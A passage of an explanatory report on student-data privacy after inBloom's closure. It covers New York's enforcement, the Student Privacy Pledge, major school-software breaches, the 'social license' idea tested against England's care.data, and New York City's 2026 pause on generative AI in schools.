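The definition led to a dispute over consent. An earlier draft made an exception when a parent, or a student aged 18 or over, asked a contractor for a product and expressly agreed to the use of the data. The department removed the exception in October 2019 after numerous comments. New York's parents had wanted to be asked for consent, but the final rule prohibited some uses even when a parent agreed.

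### Who has been punished

The best-known case under section 2-d involves College Board, the nonprofit that runs the SAT and Advanced Placement exams. On February 13, 2024, it agreed to pay New York $750,000. Goodwin's *College Board Settles for $750,000 Penalty for Sharing and Selling Student Data* (2024) calls this the first major settlement with a contractor under the law. Many students took the exams at school, under contracts between College Board and their districts. College Board invited them to join a search service and licensed their details to colleges and scholarship programs, which used the information to recruit. Hunton's *College Board Agrees to Settle with the New York Attorney General* reports that College Board was also accused of using data from the schools to send its own marketing.

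New York found that College Board had improperly licensed the information of more than 237,000 students in 2019 alone, according to Insurance Journal's *College Board to Pay Penalty and Stop Monetizing New York Students’ Data* (2024). The penalty comes to about $3.16 per student, and less if other years are included. The settlement also stopped College Board from making money from the data it receives through New York schools, a restriction that probably cost it more than the fine.

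College Board (2024) stressed in a statement that the pupils had opted in to the service. It had also stopped offering the service during in-school tests in 2022, at the education department's request and before the investigation began. The state's case did not depend on whether pupils had agreed, because New York bars contractors from using school data for commercial purposes. Even the exception that the department dropped in 2019 would not have covered most of these pupils, who were under 18 and had opted in without their parents.

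The 2019 licensing predated the new regulations, so the state could not have relied on their definition of marketing for that year. It did not need to, because licensing pupils' names for recruitment is marketing under any ordinary meaning of the word. College Board settled, so no court decided how far the ban goes, and a company that only wants to improve its reading app cannot learn much from the case.

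California has rarely enforced its student-data rules. In November 2025, its attorney general joined those of New York and Connecticut in a $5.1 million settlement with Illuminate Education, a school software company. That case concerned a data breach and poor security, and did not test SOPIPA's bans on advertising, sale and profiling.

Louisiana's act has the harshest penalties of the three, but Anderson mentions no prosecutions in an account of its first five years. A prosecutor would have had little to gain from charging a principal over an honor roll, and a company with a contract was allowed to do most of what it wanted. The threat of jail still changed how schools behaved, with teachers going from house to house to collect signatures.

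## Did students' data become safer after inBloom closed?

Students' data probably did not become safer after inBloom closed, judging by later thefts. In December 2024 hackers copied the records of more than 60 million students from PowerSchool, which supplies student information systems to thousands of schools and districts. inBloom's nine states had about 11 million students in total. But PowerSchool and similar companies held children's records before inBloom opened, so its closure did not create the danger. It is harder to say whether inBloom would have reduced it.

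### Closed products filled the gap

Bulger and colleagues asked in 2017 whether student data was safer without inBloom, but left the question open. They reported that within two years of the closure, private companies had moved into the space inBloom left. Interviewees mentioned Google Apps for Education, Clever and Class Dojo, among others. Districts adopted such products piecemeal. Most were proprietary, so only the company controlled the code, and they connected with each other no better than earlier school software had.

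The study argues that inBloom's openness hurt it. Because inBloom worked in public, people saw the false starts and uncertainties that a private company goes through out of sight. Other companies had reason to conclude that they should keep quiet, a lesson the study calls "tragic."

The argument is partly right. Critics took some of their most damaging material, including the list of more than 400 fields and the line about security, from documents that inBloom had published. A company that published neither would have given them much less material. But inBloom and its partners were much less open about their decisions than about the software, and opponents had to trace those decisions through public records requests. That secrecy probably harmed inBloom as much as its openness did.

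Streichenberger told the researchers that many educational software companies had a vague privacy policy or none before the attacks on inBloom made them ask which data they needed and how long to keep it. He had an obvious interest in finding some good in the failure, and later breaches suggest that two of the larger companies had not acted on those questions.

### The Student Privacy Pledge

The industry's main response was the voluntary Student Privacy Pledge, which the Future of Privacy Forum and the Software and Information Industry Association launched on October 7, 2014, less than six months after inBloom announced its closure. Companies that signed made a dozen commitments about collecting, keeping, using and sharing students' information. One was not to sell it, a promise that the Data Quality Campaign's founder singled out in Spaces4Learning's *The Data Quality Campaign Statement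 on K–12 School Service Provider Pledge* (2014). The Pledge had 323 signatories by January 2017 and nearly 500 over its lifetime, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Student Privacy Pledge* (2025).

Nobody inspected a company before it signed the Student Privacy Pledge. If a company broke its public promise, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or a state attorney general could treat that as deception. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argued in 2016 that loopholes in the fine print kept the Pledge from protecting pupils. The Future of Privacy Forum issued a revised version in 2020, but Ferrari (2021), writing for the EFF in *FPF’s 2020 Student Privacy Pledge*, said the new version still gave schools and parents "false assurance."

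The Future of Privacy Forum investigated when it learned of a complaint. After security researchers found about 4 million Raptor Technologies records stored without a password, the Forum placed the company under review, then restored it to full status in March 2024 (Future of Privacy Forum, *FPF Restores Raptor Technologies to the Student Privacy Pledge*, 2024). It first removed a company, Illuminate Education, in August 2022, nearly eight years after the pledge's launch (THE Journal, *Illuminate Education Booted from Student Privacy Pledge*, 2022). It referred Illuminate to the FTC and the attorneys general of California and New York, all of whom later acted, though New York was already investigating. It removed PowerSchool in 2025 after trying several times to get more information from the company (Future of Privacy Forum, *FPF Removes PowerSchool from Student Privacy Pledge*).

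On April 25, 2025, the Forum retired the Pledge. It said that more than 40 states had passed laws that bound software companies whether or not they had signed, and that the Pledge had "served its purpose." Former signatories must still keep their promises about data they collected as members. The Forum suggested that companies instead adopt a standard contract from the Student Data Privacy Consortium, a group of schools, officials and vendors formed in 2015.

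Unlike a general promise, a contract gives a company obligations to a particular district. But a district cannot tell from either a contract or the Pledge whether the company's security works. Illuminate and PowerSchool had both signed the Pledge.

### Illuminate

Illuminate sells software that schools use to track pupils' attendance, grades, behavior and mental health. In late December 2021 a hacker entered its databases with the login of an employee who had left three and a half years earlier. The FTC alleged that the hacker gained access to data on 10.1 million students, including their addresses, birth dates, school records and health information. According to the agency, another company had warned Illuminate about weaknesses in its network in January 2020, but Illuminate kept student data in plain text, which anyone who reached the files could read, until at least January 2022. It waited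 nearly two years to notify some districts, which together had more than 380,000 students.

New York's section 2-d already required contractors to encrypt students' records. In the November 2025 settlement, the state received $1.7 million, or $1 for each of its 1.7 million affected students. College Board had paid the state about three times as much per student for licensing names to colleges. California received $3.25 million for 3 million students and Connecticut $150,000 for 28,610, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Enters into Settlement in First Action* (2025). The settlement was the first under Connecticut's student privacy law, which dates from 2016.

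The FTC proposed its own order on December 1, 2025, and later finalized it with changes. Illuminate must run a proper security program and delete personal data it does not need. The final version also forbids it to collect more data than its services reasonably require. Breaking such an order can cost a company up to $51,744 per violation. Each of these measures came at least three years after the theft.

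### PowerSchool

The PowerSchool breach began in much the same way. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, in *Worcester College Student Sentenced to Four Years in Prison for Cyber Extortions* (2025), Matthew Lane, a student, used stolen login credentials to enter the network of a company that served school systems, then sent students' and teachers' data to a server he had leased in Ukraine. Prosecutors did not name the company, but The Record identified it as PowerSchool.

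The stolen data included Social Security numbers, medical information, home addresses and parents' details. According to Privacy International's *PowerSchool data breach victims*, some districts told reporters that the hackers had taken all their historical records, in some cases going back more than a decade. Many of the 60 million had therefore probably left school.

The Record reported that about 6,500 of PowerSchool's 18,000 client districts and schools lost data. The company has acknowledged that it did not have multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. SecurityWeek reported the security firm CrowdStrike's finding that hackers had entered PowerSchool's customer support portal months before the main theft.

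The hackers demanded about $2.85 million in Bitcoin. PowerSchool paid them to erase the data, but the hackers kept it and began extorting individual districts in the United States and Canada, according to SecurityWeek. In October 2025 a judge sentenced Lane to four years in prison and ordered him to pay about $14 million in restitution. By then he had returned roughly $160,000.

The Texas Attorney General sued PowerSchool in September 2025 over the theft of records on more than 880,000 schoolchildren and teachers in the state. The stolen records included children's bus stops, which a stranger could use to find a child. Texas schools require parents to supply much of this information at enrollment, so families could not have kept it out of the system by refusing consent.

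Families elsewhere filed more than 50 class actions, which the courts have combined into one case (Haimson, 2026, *In which NYC Department of Education proves once again*). Because parents cannot sue under FERPA, the case has to rest on other laws.

### The breaches of 2026

The largest known theft of a single state's student records came this year. On September 25, Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs California's state tests, discovered that hackers had been copying files from one of its transfer sites since May 22. Greig (2026) reported in *California warns all public school students of data stolen in contractor breach* that the theft covered everyone enrolled in the state's public schools since 2023, as well as some students who had left as early as 2006. The schools enroll more than 5.7 million students in a single year. The files recorded students' disabilities, countries of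 origin and test results, and whether they qualified for a program for homeless children. Similar kinds of data had alarmed inBloom's critics in 2013.

Hackers also broke into Frontline Education, a school software company, in August. The breach first appeared to involve data on 1.3 million people, but the company told Indiana regulators that the total was more than 3 million staff and students, according to *Over 3 Million People Hit by Frontline Education Data Breach* (Kovacs, 2026). *Frontline Education Data Breach Impacts Over 1.3 Million* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the hackers exploited a flaw in another company's software.

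In April the hacking group ShinyHunters breached Canvas, a program that teachers use to run courses. Michael Klein of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, coordinated the American states' response. In the institute's *Between a Breach and a Hard Place*, he recalled feeling like "one person holding together a sector," because the federal government lacked the staff and authority to do the job.

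### Did central storage return?

Companies continued to store student records centrally after inBloom closed. PowerSchool already held records on more children than attended school in inBloom's nine states. Even New York's ban left districts free to hire such companies. If thousands of districts each sign a lawful contract with the same company, it will hold more records than any single state would have given inBloom.

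In principle, each district's data stays separate from the others', and inBloom had given its critics the same assurance. The PowerSchool theft showed that this separation, which stops one district from reading another's records, does not stop a thief who steals a login that the company uses to maintain them all. inBloom's staff would presumably have needed such logins too.

ETS is a closer parallel to inBloom because the state chose one company and sent it data on every pupil. New York's ban covers only dashboard data, so a copy of it would not have prevented that theft.

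### Would inBloom have prevented these thefts?

inBloom's opponents can fairly claim that they were right about the danger. The data thefts they feared did happen, but at other companies. They also feared that students' data would be used for marketing, and PowerSchool agreed to pay $17.25 million to settle claims that its Naviance platform had disclosed students' data to third parties for that purpose. These cases do not show that inBloom would have failed in the same way.

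Defenders of inBloom say it was better protected than the systems that outlasted it. Rob Curtin, a Microsoft executive, told Bulger and colleagues that it offered more security and tighter control over access than most districts had at the time. The security failures at Illuminate and PowerSchool were basic ones, and inBloom encrypted its records.

PowerSchool had advertised "the highest security standards," and Illuminate had promised districts that it would encrypt their data, so a company's description of its own security is weak evidence. One independent review favored inBloom, but a technical expert who had studied the project told Bulger and colleagues that its builders had no experience with the database they chose, MongoDB, and called the choice "ridiculous."

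The defenders' case also depends on which systems inBloom would have replaced.

| Breach | Where the records were | What inBloom might have changed |
|---|---|---|
| PowerSchool, 2024 | Districts' student information systems | Very little, since districts would still have needed them |
| Illuminate, 2021 | A company's own copies, used for tracking pupils | Perhaps fewer copies, if companies had read records from inBloom instead |
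| ETS, 2026 | A site for transferring files for state tests | Perhaps fewer bulk files, if ETS had used inBloom's API |
| New York City, 2023 | The district's file-transfer software | The same |

In the largest case, then, inBloom would have added another copy of the data rather than replaced an existing one. The argument for inBloom is strongest in the other three, because its API was meant to replace file transfers. But a thief with a stolen login can also download records through an API, and nothing would have forced companies to delete the records they had already fetched.

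Keeping records within a district would not have solved the problem either. In 2023, hackers used a flaw in New York City's own file-transfer software to copy about 19,000 files, according to the NYC Department of Education's *Data Security Incidents*. An attack on the Los Angeles school district exposed about 2,000 student assessment records. Some of the records in the stolen files were almost 30 years old, Cybersecurity Dive reported. These thefts were much smaller than the one from PowerSchool, which supports the opponents' argument about scale, but about 13,000 districts could each make the same mistakes.

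Answering this question would require comparing how many student records were stolen per million students from central and scattered systems over the same years. The states' longitudinal data systems would be a good test of central storage, because most states have run one for years. It would also help to know how much data companies keep when they can look up records on request. No such comparison appears to exist, and one would be hard to make. For example, PowerSchool did not disclose how many people had their data exposed, and some districts did not learn of Illuminate's breach for nearly two years.

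The two cases can be compared by how much the public could find out. Parents knew enough about inBloom's plans to stop it before any known theft, while PowerSchool's clients learned how weak its protection was only after the data had been stolen.

### A vote in New York City

On October 28, 2026, New York City's Panel for Educational Policy, which votes on the school system's contracts, considered extending one with PowerSchool for a program that records teachers' absences. The city's education department judged the company a responsible vendor, and its security office advised that the breach raised no major concerns, according to Haimson, who spoke against the contract. The panel approved the extension, with all 13 of the mayor's appointees voting in favor and all five members elected by parents voting against.

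The views of five parent representatives don't show what the city's parents think overall, and the five were judging one company's record, not schools in general. Still, the split resembles the one over inBloom, with officials satisfied by a legal and technical review and parents' representatives wanting a say in who holds the data. Haimson proposed that the department build its own absence program, which she thought would take a few weeks.

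Replacing a vendor might work for a simple tool. *Canvas is back in the classroom despite security concerns following hack* (Mangrum, 2026) reports that experts doubt school districts can do this for larger systems. Schools in Virginia had gone back to Canvas by August, four months after the breach. North Carolina did drop PowerSchool, but a family can't make that choice if its district keeps the system.

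## What is a social license, and does it explain these failures?

A social license is the public's continuing acceptance of an activity, which legal permission alone does not provide. inBloom's plan for New York was lawful but failed because too few people accepted it. care.data, a plan to copy the records of England's family doctors into a national store, failed for the same reason. NHS England, which runs the country's public health service, suspended care.data in February 2014, two months before inBloom announced its closure, and abandoned it in 2016. Researchers blamed care.data's failure on the lack of a social license. The idea describes both failures well, but it would not have been a good way to predict which data systems would fail.

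### From mining to medical records

According to the usual account, Jim Cooney of the Canadian gold company Placer Dome invented the term "social license." In 1996 a waste dam failed at one of the company's mines in the Philippines, and toxic mud buried a village. In an American opinion poll that year, mining ranked last of 24 industries, behind tobacco. Cooney told World Bank officials in 1997 that the mining industry needed a "social license to operate," and mining companies took up the phrase.

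Cooney helped spread the term, but others had used it before him. Vanclay (2026), in *Questioning the origin of the expression ‘social licence to operate’*, found it in an American doctoral thesis awarded in May 1996, a Shell executive's speech that June and an Australian banker's remarks in August. All three used it as though their audience already knew it. Vanclay thinks it probably grew out of "licence to operate," which British executives used in the early 1990s for a company's standing with its customers, employees and neighbors. The organizer of a British inquiry into the future of business recalled hearing that phrase in 1992 from a former BP director, who said it was common in the extractive industries.

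Those industries had a practical reason to care, since a company cannot move a mine and angry neighbors can stop work there. In 1996 the mining company BHP settled a lawsuit with landholders along the Ok Tedi river in Papua New Guinea. Its deputy chairman, Jerry Ellis, said afterwards that a company needed a "social licence," meaning broad community consent, and that BHP had not listened carefully enough. Managers at the Canadian logging company MacMillan Bloedel could not find a definition of the term, so they defined it themselves as "meeting social expectations beyond the law."

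Medical researchers had a second source for the idea. In the 1950s the sociologist Everett Hughes described how society licenses certain occupations to do things it forbids to everyone else, such as cutting people open in surgery. Mary Dixon-Woods and Richard Ashcroft applied this to medical research in 2008, and Dixon-Woods later used it to explain what happened to care.data.

### The levels of acceptance

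Ian Thomson and Robert Boutilier, who advised mining companies, set out a four-level model of social license in 2011. A project rises through the levels by gaining legitimacy, then credibility, then trust.

| Level | How the community sees the project | What a project needs to get there |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld or withdrawn | It rejects the project | Nothing |
| Acceptance | It lets the project go ahead | Legitimacy: the project respects local norms, including unwritten ones |
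| Approval | It supports the project | Credibility: people believe the company and have agreed with it who will do what |
| Identification | It regards the project as partly its own | Trust: people will risk a loss that depends on how the company behaves |

The order helps explain why inBloom's reassurances failed. Its encryption, the review by a security consultant and its denials that it sold data all bore on its credibility, or whether people could believe it. Parents who complained that nobody had asked them were disputing its legitimacy. In Thomson and Boutilier's terms, inBloom was trying to win approval before it had gained acceptance.

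The model works less well where a community is divided, because it has no rule for deciding whose view should count. In Jefferson County, teachers wanted inBloom's dashboard in their classrooms the next day, while some parents campaigned to stop the project.

A project can also lose acceptance it once had. The University of Edinburgh (2021) advises the leaders of health research projects to keep showing the community that they are trustworthy and, at the end, to show what social value the research produced.

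### Objections to the idea

Nobody issues a social license. In 2003, the president of the mining company Newmont said that a company could not get one by applying to a government ministry, a remark that researchers for the Northern Ireland Assembly quote. Convivium's *social licence and democratic institutions* treats the lack of an issuer as a basic defect, because a license is permission from someone with the authority to give it, and campaigners who cite favorable polls have no such authority. *Canadian Experience with Social Licence to Operate* (2019) argues that the concept threatens the rule of law, because people use it to deny the validity of decisions that followed proper legal procedure.

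This objection has little force in New York. inBloom's opponents lost in court but then persuaded an elected legislature, which had the right to end the project. The objection is stronger in England, where Parliament had authorized the collection of patients' records but officials stopped it under public pressure.

Researchers also have no accepted way to measure a social license. Vanclay thinks they should not try, because the term is only a metaphor. He adds that protest shows that a project lacks a license, but that a project can also lack one without any protest. Opinion polls can mislead too. They find strong support for wind power in general, but people who live near a proposed wind farm are often less keen. Even Boutilier, in *How inter-sectoral power relations condition the meaning of the social licence*, complains that writers on the subject talk past one another because they make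 different assumptions about who grants the license and who seeks it.

Companies have an interest in the vagueness of the term. *Social licence and mining* (Owen and Kemp, 2013) argues that the mining industry adopted the term in response to opposition and to keep its projects viable. According to the paper, the term drew attention to social issues but gave the industry no way to restore the confidence of the communities it had affected.

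The term has since spread to AI, with the same risk. In *Why Talking about Ethics Is Not Enough*, de Oliveira and Ruiz (2021) proposed that financial technology companies form an association to create a social license for their use of AI. They wanted customers and others to take part, and they warned against ethical codes that exist only for show. Still, the association would be setting up the license that its own members need, and Vanclay says that a community grants a license and a company cannot simply claim to have one.

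### care.data

In 2006 the Academy of Medical Sciences, a British scientific body, argued that officials were too cautious about research on patients' records. A committee could approve such research without patients' consent, and the Academy thought the committee was stricter than patients themselves would be. The Academy reported strong public support for the research.

The Health and Social Care Act 2012 made a much larger program, care.data, possible. The Act created the Health and Social Care Information Centre and let it obtain identifiable records from family doctors, whose contracts obliged them to hand the records over unless a patient opted out. Under care.data, software would collect information each month on most routine consultations. The program's six aims included better care, more choice for patients, and economic growth from making England "the default location" for health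 services research.

NHS England announced the program in a leaflet called *Better Information Means Better Care*. Its faults were basic:

- It came addressed to households instead of individuals, so it could pass for junk mail.
- It mentioned care.data only to direct readers to a website.
- It explained the benefits of sharing records but none of the risks, although the Information Centre had acknowledged a small risk that someone could identify patients with rare diseases.
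- It left unclear who could use the data and for what.
- It included no form for opting out.

Patients who wanted to opt out had to go to their doctors, who received no extra resources for the task. Within weeks of the campaign's start, patients and doctors had raised so many objections that NHS England suspended the program for six months, and it never recovered.

*The social licence for research* (Carter, Laurie and Dixon-Woods, 2015) argues that Parliament could give care.data legal authority but not legitimacy. Earlier studies had found that the details of a consent form matter little to most people who take part in medical research. They agree because they trust the people who ask, believe the research is properly regulated and think it will do some good. A leaflet or form serves mainly to show that the organizers can be trusted, and care.data's leaflet did that badly.

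Carter and colleagues describe two further problems. First, monthly transfers of records to a national body altered the confidential relationship between patients and their family doctors. Second, the program's aim of economic growth made it uncertain whether it served the public good, when some people feared that insurance companies might get the records. From this they derive three conditions for a social license. The first is reciprocity, which must begin with two-way communication. The second is that nobody exploits the people whose data is used, and the third is that the work serves the public good under rules that hold researchers to account.

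The argument fits the facts, but it rests on studies of volunteers in particular research projects. Carter and colleagues acknowledge that these findings may not apply to a whole population, and they offer no surveys of or interviews with people who objected to care.data. Flaws in the program offer a plainer explanation. *Care.data and access to UK health records* found that the program protected anonymity badly, had an unsuitable opt-out and lacked clear criteria for access. Those flaws might have made it fail whatever the public thought about data sharing in general. Vezyridis and Timmons, in *Understanding the care.data conundrum*, analyzed the same dispute through Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which overlaps with Carter and colleagues' point about confidences given to a doctor.

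### The second attempt

After the closure, van Staa and colleagues wrote that failed data projects had eroded public trust. From May 25, 2018, patients in England could use a single national opt-out to keep their confidential data out of most research and planning. The government tried again on May 12, 2021, with General Practice Data for Planning and Research, a central database of family doctors' records that would replace names with codes. Patients had six weeks to opt out before the first deadline.

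Tazare, Henderson and colleagues (2024), in *NHS national data opt-outs*, found that 1,339,862 people then opted out between the end of May and the end of June, raising the share of patients who had opted out from 2.77 to 4.97 percent. The share more than doubled among people in their forties, from 2.89 to 6.04 percent, but hardly changed among children under ten, whose parents would have had to act for them. Campaigners had objected that the plan was not open enough, much as others had objected to care.data. The government postponed the collection that summer.

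The national opt-out rate was almost the same in January 2024 (5.40 percent) as in November 2021 (5.39 percent). This may be because the distrust did not fade, or only because people who have opted out seldom bother to opt back in.

Whether the 2021 plan had a social license depends on how the term is defined. If it means that most people do not object, the plan had one, because about 95 percent of patients never opted out. If it means that most people know about a plan and agree with it, it is unknown whether the plan had one, because many of the 95 percent may never have heard of it.

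The opt-outs also damage research in a way that is hard to correct. Tazare and colleagues worked through a hypothetical study of a rare cancer that had an 80 percent chance of detecting a real rise in cases. If 5 percent of patients opted out at random, the chance would fall only to 78 percent. The greater danger is that certain kinds of patients opt out more often than others. If people with anxiety and people with a rare cancer were both more likely to opt out, a study could find a link between the two conditions where none exists. Researchers cannot check for this because they no longer have the records of the patients who opted out.

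### England in 2026

The government is now trying something broader, a Health Bill that would create a single patient record for everyone in England. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Estimated impact of the introduction of the single patient record* (2026) explains how officials estimated the clinical hours, money and hospital visits the record would save. Patients might notice making fewer hospital visits, whereas NHS England had presented care.data's benefits mostly as national.

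The old objections have come back. Each family doctors' practice still controls its own patients' records. In *Data sovereignty and stewardship* (2026), Ali, a trainee family doctor in London, warns that the government proposes to move that control from clinicians to politicians, and she worries about the health service's reliance on foreign technology. Just Treatment's *NHS patients urge GPs to prevent sharing of data with Palantir's platform* (2026) describes a patients' campaign against passing records to a system supplied by an American company. Morning Star's *Control of NHS patient records handed to US private equity firm* reports that the investment firm TPG has bought Optum UK, whose software holds the records of most English practices.

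The use of patients' records for research is a separate dispute. medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) accuses researchers of working around patients' choices, and says there is no evidence that a prominent AI model trained on patients' records has succeeded. medConfidential campaigned against care.data, so it is hardly neutral, but its complaint concerns the promise the opt-out depends on. If patients come to believe that opting out does not work, the government will lose its best answer to people who object.

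### inBloom and care.data compared

| | inBloom, mainly in New York | care.data |
|---|---|---|
| Legality | A judge upheld the plan | Parliament had authorized the collection |
| Consent | Parents had no opt-out | Patients had an opt-out that the leaflet explained badly |
| Commercial access | Software companies that a state or district approved | Rules left unclear which companies could use the data |
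| Visible benefit | Better teaching, with no evidence yet | Better care and research, described mostly at a national level |
| Prior grievances | Testing, school closures, Rupert Murdoch, ARIS | Unease about private companies in the health service |
| How it stopped | The legislature banned it and other partners left | NHS England suspended it and later closed it |

Both plans were lawful, but that did not protect them. inBloom's opponents asked for an opt-out above almost anything else. care.data, unlike inBloom, had one, but the plan lasted only weeks after its publicity campaign began. The leaflet gave patients so little help in opting out that care.data is not a fair test of a well-run opt-out. It does suggest that New York could not have rescued inBloom merely by adding an opt-out box to a form.

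care.data also had the better case on benefits. Researchers had studied family doctors' records for decades, and the Academy of Medical Sciences could list what they had learned. inBloom could offer only a hope that its tools would help children learn. Real evidence of benefit therefore did not save care.data, perhaps because few patients had heard of it.

The comparison with care.data weakens the claim that inBloom's sponsors doomed it. care.data failed faster than inBloom did, without Murdoch, the Gates Foundation or a quarrel over school tests. England had its own argument about private companies in public services, so the cases are not entirely independent, but a data project can evidently provoke a revolt without notorious backers.

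How each project ended affected what came next. New York's ban meant the state could not build another inBloom without changing the law. NHS England closed care.data by its own decision, and the government launched a similar plan five years later.

### A database that people left alone

Britain's Clinical Practice Research Datalink, formerly the General Practice Research Database, has also gathered family doctors' records since 1987, without a comparable revolt. According to *The use of electronic patient records for medical research*, by September 2014 the Datalink held usable records on 13.58 million patients from 684 practices, including 5.69 million still registered with them. Fewer than 0.5 percent of patients in those practices had opted out.

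It collected the same kind of records as care.data, from the same kind of doctors, and also used an opt-out. Some differences may explain the calm. It took anonymized records only from practices that chose to contribute, which covered about 8.8 percent of the population, while care.data required every practice in England to take part. A patient's own doctors therefore still had a say, which fits Carter and colleagues' view that care.data upset the relationship between doctor and patient. Its purpose was also easier to state, because it existed for health research and not for economic growth.

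The other possibility is that few patients knew about it. Carter and colleagues cite a review that found people were generally unaware that researchers use medical records at all. An opt-out rate below 0.5 percent could result from approval, indifference or ignorance, and the figure is not enough to tell which. The database ran for 27 years on an opt-out without a public fight, but that does not show that patients would have agreed if each had received a clear letter.

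Scotland is another, less conclusive comparison. Researchers and officials there worked within existing rules instead of passing a new law, and built on public consultations. For each project they weighed the risks and chose among consent, anonymization and official authorization. Carter and colleagues present this as the better approach but give no figures on what the Scottish public thought of it.

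### Prediction or label?

A concept predicts failure only if someone can apply it before the outcome is known. *Getting a Social License* (2019) reports that, in theory, the quality of relations between a mining company and its neighbors reliably predicts whether they will coexist peacefully. A researcher could test this by measuring relations first and counting protests later. For data projects, people have usually concluded that the license was missing only after a protest, so the term does little more than label the protest.

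Carter and colleagues come closest to a prediction. They published their conditions for a social license in January 2015, six years before the government announced its 2021 plan. The plan fell short on communication, since it gave patients little time and drew complaints that it wasn't open enough, and more than a million people opted out in a month. But anyone who remembered care.data could have guessed this without the concept of a social license.

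Projects that broke Carter and colleagues' conditions and survived are a harder test of those conditions. American school software companies held millions of children's records without asking parents, and few people objected until hackers stole them. Clever connected 10,000 schools to outside software without an outcry. Britain's research database ran for decades on the records of patients who may never have heard of it. A forecaster relying on the conditions would have expected trouble in all these cases and been wrong for years.

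Visibility probably accounts for much of the difference. Neil Gunningham, Robert Kagan and Dorothy Thornton studied 14 pulp mills in four countries and found that pressure from neighbors and environmental groups helped explain why some mills did more than the law required. They found very little such pressure on small American trucking firms, mainly because hardly anyone notices them. inBloom launched nationally, and NHS England posted leaflets to households across the country, so in both cases people could object to a specific program before the decision was final.

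Organizers of a project can therefore use the concept to identify the objections they will meet if people start to pay attention, but not to predict whether or when people will. The single patient record will be a fairer test of the concept than care.data was, because its conditions are open to inspection before patients react. PoliticsHome's *The single patient record must have trust built into it* (December 1, 2026) argues that success depends on writing trust and patients' rights into the bill. Members of Parliament can check whether the bill does so before they vote on it.

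## How did the campaign over student data return as a campaign over AI in schools?

On September 2, 2026, New York City banned pupils from preschool to eighth grade from using generative AI in school for a year. Los Angeles blocked it for pupils of every age the same day. Leonie Haimson, who had led the campaign against inBloom, helped lead the campaign to pause AI in New York's schools, and she again accused schools and their vendors of misusing children's data. But her petition gave four reasons for a pause, and three of them (learning, the climate and cost) had little to do with pupils' records.

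### From the ChatGPT block to the moratorium

New York City's education department first restricted AI in January 2023 by blocking ChatGPT on school devices and networks, according to Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*. David Banks, then the schools chancellor, reversed the policy that May, writing that "knee-jerk fear" had hidden the technology's potential.

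In June 2025 a later chancellor, Melissa Aviles-Ramos, appointed a working group on AI that included Haimson. Haimson recalled in her 2026 slides, *Why we need a moratorium on use of AI*, that the department would not give the group a list of the AI products already in schools because it had signed non-disclosure agreements with the companies. In the fall of 2025 parents, teachers and students launched the AI Moratorium Coalition, or AIM. Its petition, Haimson's *Please enact a two-year moratorium on the use of generative AI*, was first addressed to Zohran Mamdani as mayor-elect. It asked him to stop new contracts for AI products and suspend the use of existing ones.

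On March 24, 2026, the department, now under Chancellor Kamar Samuels, published draft guidance that sorted uses of AI into traffic-light categories (New York City Public Schools, 2026). The draft recommended AI for brainstorming, scheduling and drafting routine messages, and barred staff from using it for grading, counseling or monitoring behavior. Most uses by pupils were rated yellow, which left the decision to teachers. The announcement included favorable statements from the president of the teachers' union and from Carmen De La Rosa, who chaired the City Council's technology committee.

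The coalition rallied at City Hall on April 16 and delivered nearly 2,000 signatures. It also brought a letter, organized by the child advocacy group Fairplay, in which more than 200 organizations and experts asked for a five-year national pause. On April 27 Samuels withdrew a proposal for an AI-themed high school. Two days later more than 100 people testified at a nearly seven-hour meeting of the Panel for Educational Policy, although AI was barely on the agenda. Chalkbeat's *The AI rebellion grows in NYC* quotes a mother who complained that the city "won't tell me what devices and applications my children are using." The panel rejected a contract for early-childhood software with AI features but approved one with the test-preparation company Kaplan, even though speakers brought up a recent breach there that affected 1.4 million people.

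By the May 8 deadline the department had received more than 6,000 comments, 48 percent of them from educators and 42 percent from parents. On May 26 Samuels told an audience at Bank Street College of Education that "we missed the mark." According to Chalkbeat's *NYC Chancellor Kamar Samuels pledges stronger AI guardrails* (2026), he had expected fear of the technology but found anger instead, along with distrust of institutions, the department's security and education technology companies.

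In a June 9 letter published by Class Size Matters (2026), 29 of the 51 council members, including De La Rosa, asked the city to "immediately pause" generative AI in schools until it had written rigorous rules with public and expert help. Some news reports described this as a demand for a two-year moratorium, but the letter mentioned two years only when describing the petition. Later that month the department postponed its final guidance, and in July Samuels asked for a pause on software purchases. The moratorium came just over five months after the draft guidance.

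### What New York's policy bans and allows

The rules below come from the policy page of New York City Public Schools. The youngest pupils are in 2-K, the city's program for two-year-olds.

| Grades | Generative AI used by pupils | Individual screen time in class |
|---|---|---|
| 2-K to 2 | Banned | None |
| 3 to 5 | Banned | No more than 30 minutes a day recommended |
| 6 to 8 | Banned | No more than 45 minutes a day recommended |
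| 9 to 12 | Five pilot programs, supervised career courses | No limit |

High schools can apply to join the pilots, which use tools for reading, mathematics and project work for 15 minutes to one class period a week. No more than 50,000 pupils can take part, about 5 percent of the system's pupils, according to *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026). Every high school pupil must also take two 45-minute lessons on how AI works and where it goes wrong. The city banned companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or romance, in all grades.

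Teachers may still use AI to plan lessons and do paperwork, but not to grade pupils or decide who moves up a grade. The policy exempts the assistive technology in disabled pupils' formal education plans, such as software that lets a child type by moving their eyes. Pupils learning English keep their translation tools.

Much of the AI in schools is built into other products. At the press conference, transcribed in the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels* (2026), officials said they would switch off the AI in more than 38 programs or drop the programs entirely. These included Amira, a tutor that listens to children read aloud, and products from the publisher HMH. Chalkbeat's *NYC’s new school AI ban explained* (2026) reported that day, eight days before classes began, that officials had not released the full list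 or settled how to enforce the ban.

A reporter asked Mamdani why he had chosen one year when campaigners wanted two. He answered that the city would study the results and extend or amend the policy if necessary. A new advisory coalition of parents, pupils, educators, officials and union representatives will report in April 2027.

The city is unlikely to learn much in a year about whether the ban helped. The ban began in every elementary and middle school at once, so no similar city schools remain for comparison. High schools volunteer for the pilots, so those that take part may differ from the rest in ways that affect results. The city describes its evaluation plan for the pilots as "limited," and the coalition's report is due before the school year ends. The AI Moratorium Coalition called the policy a step in the right direction but complained about the lack of measures for judging AI tools.

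### Los Angeles

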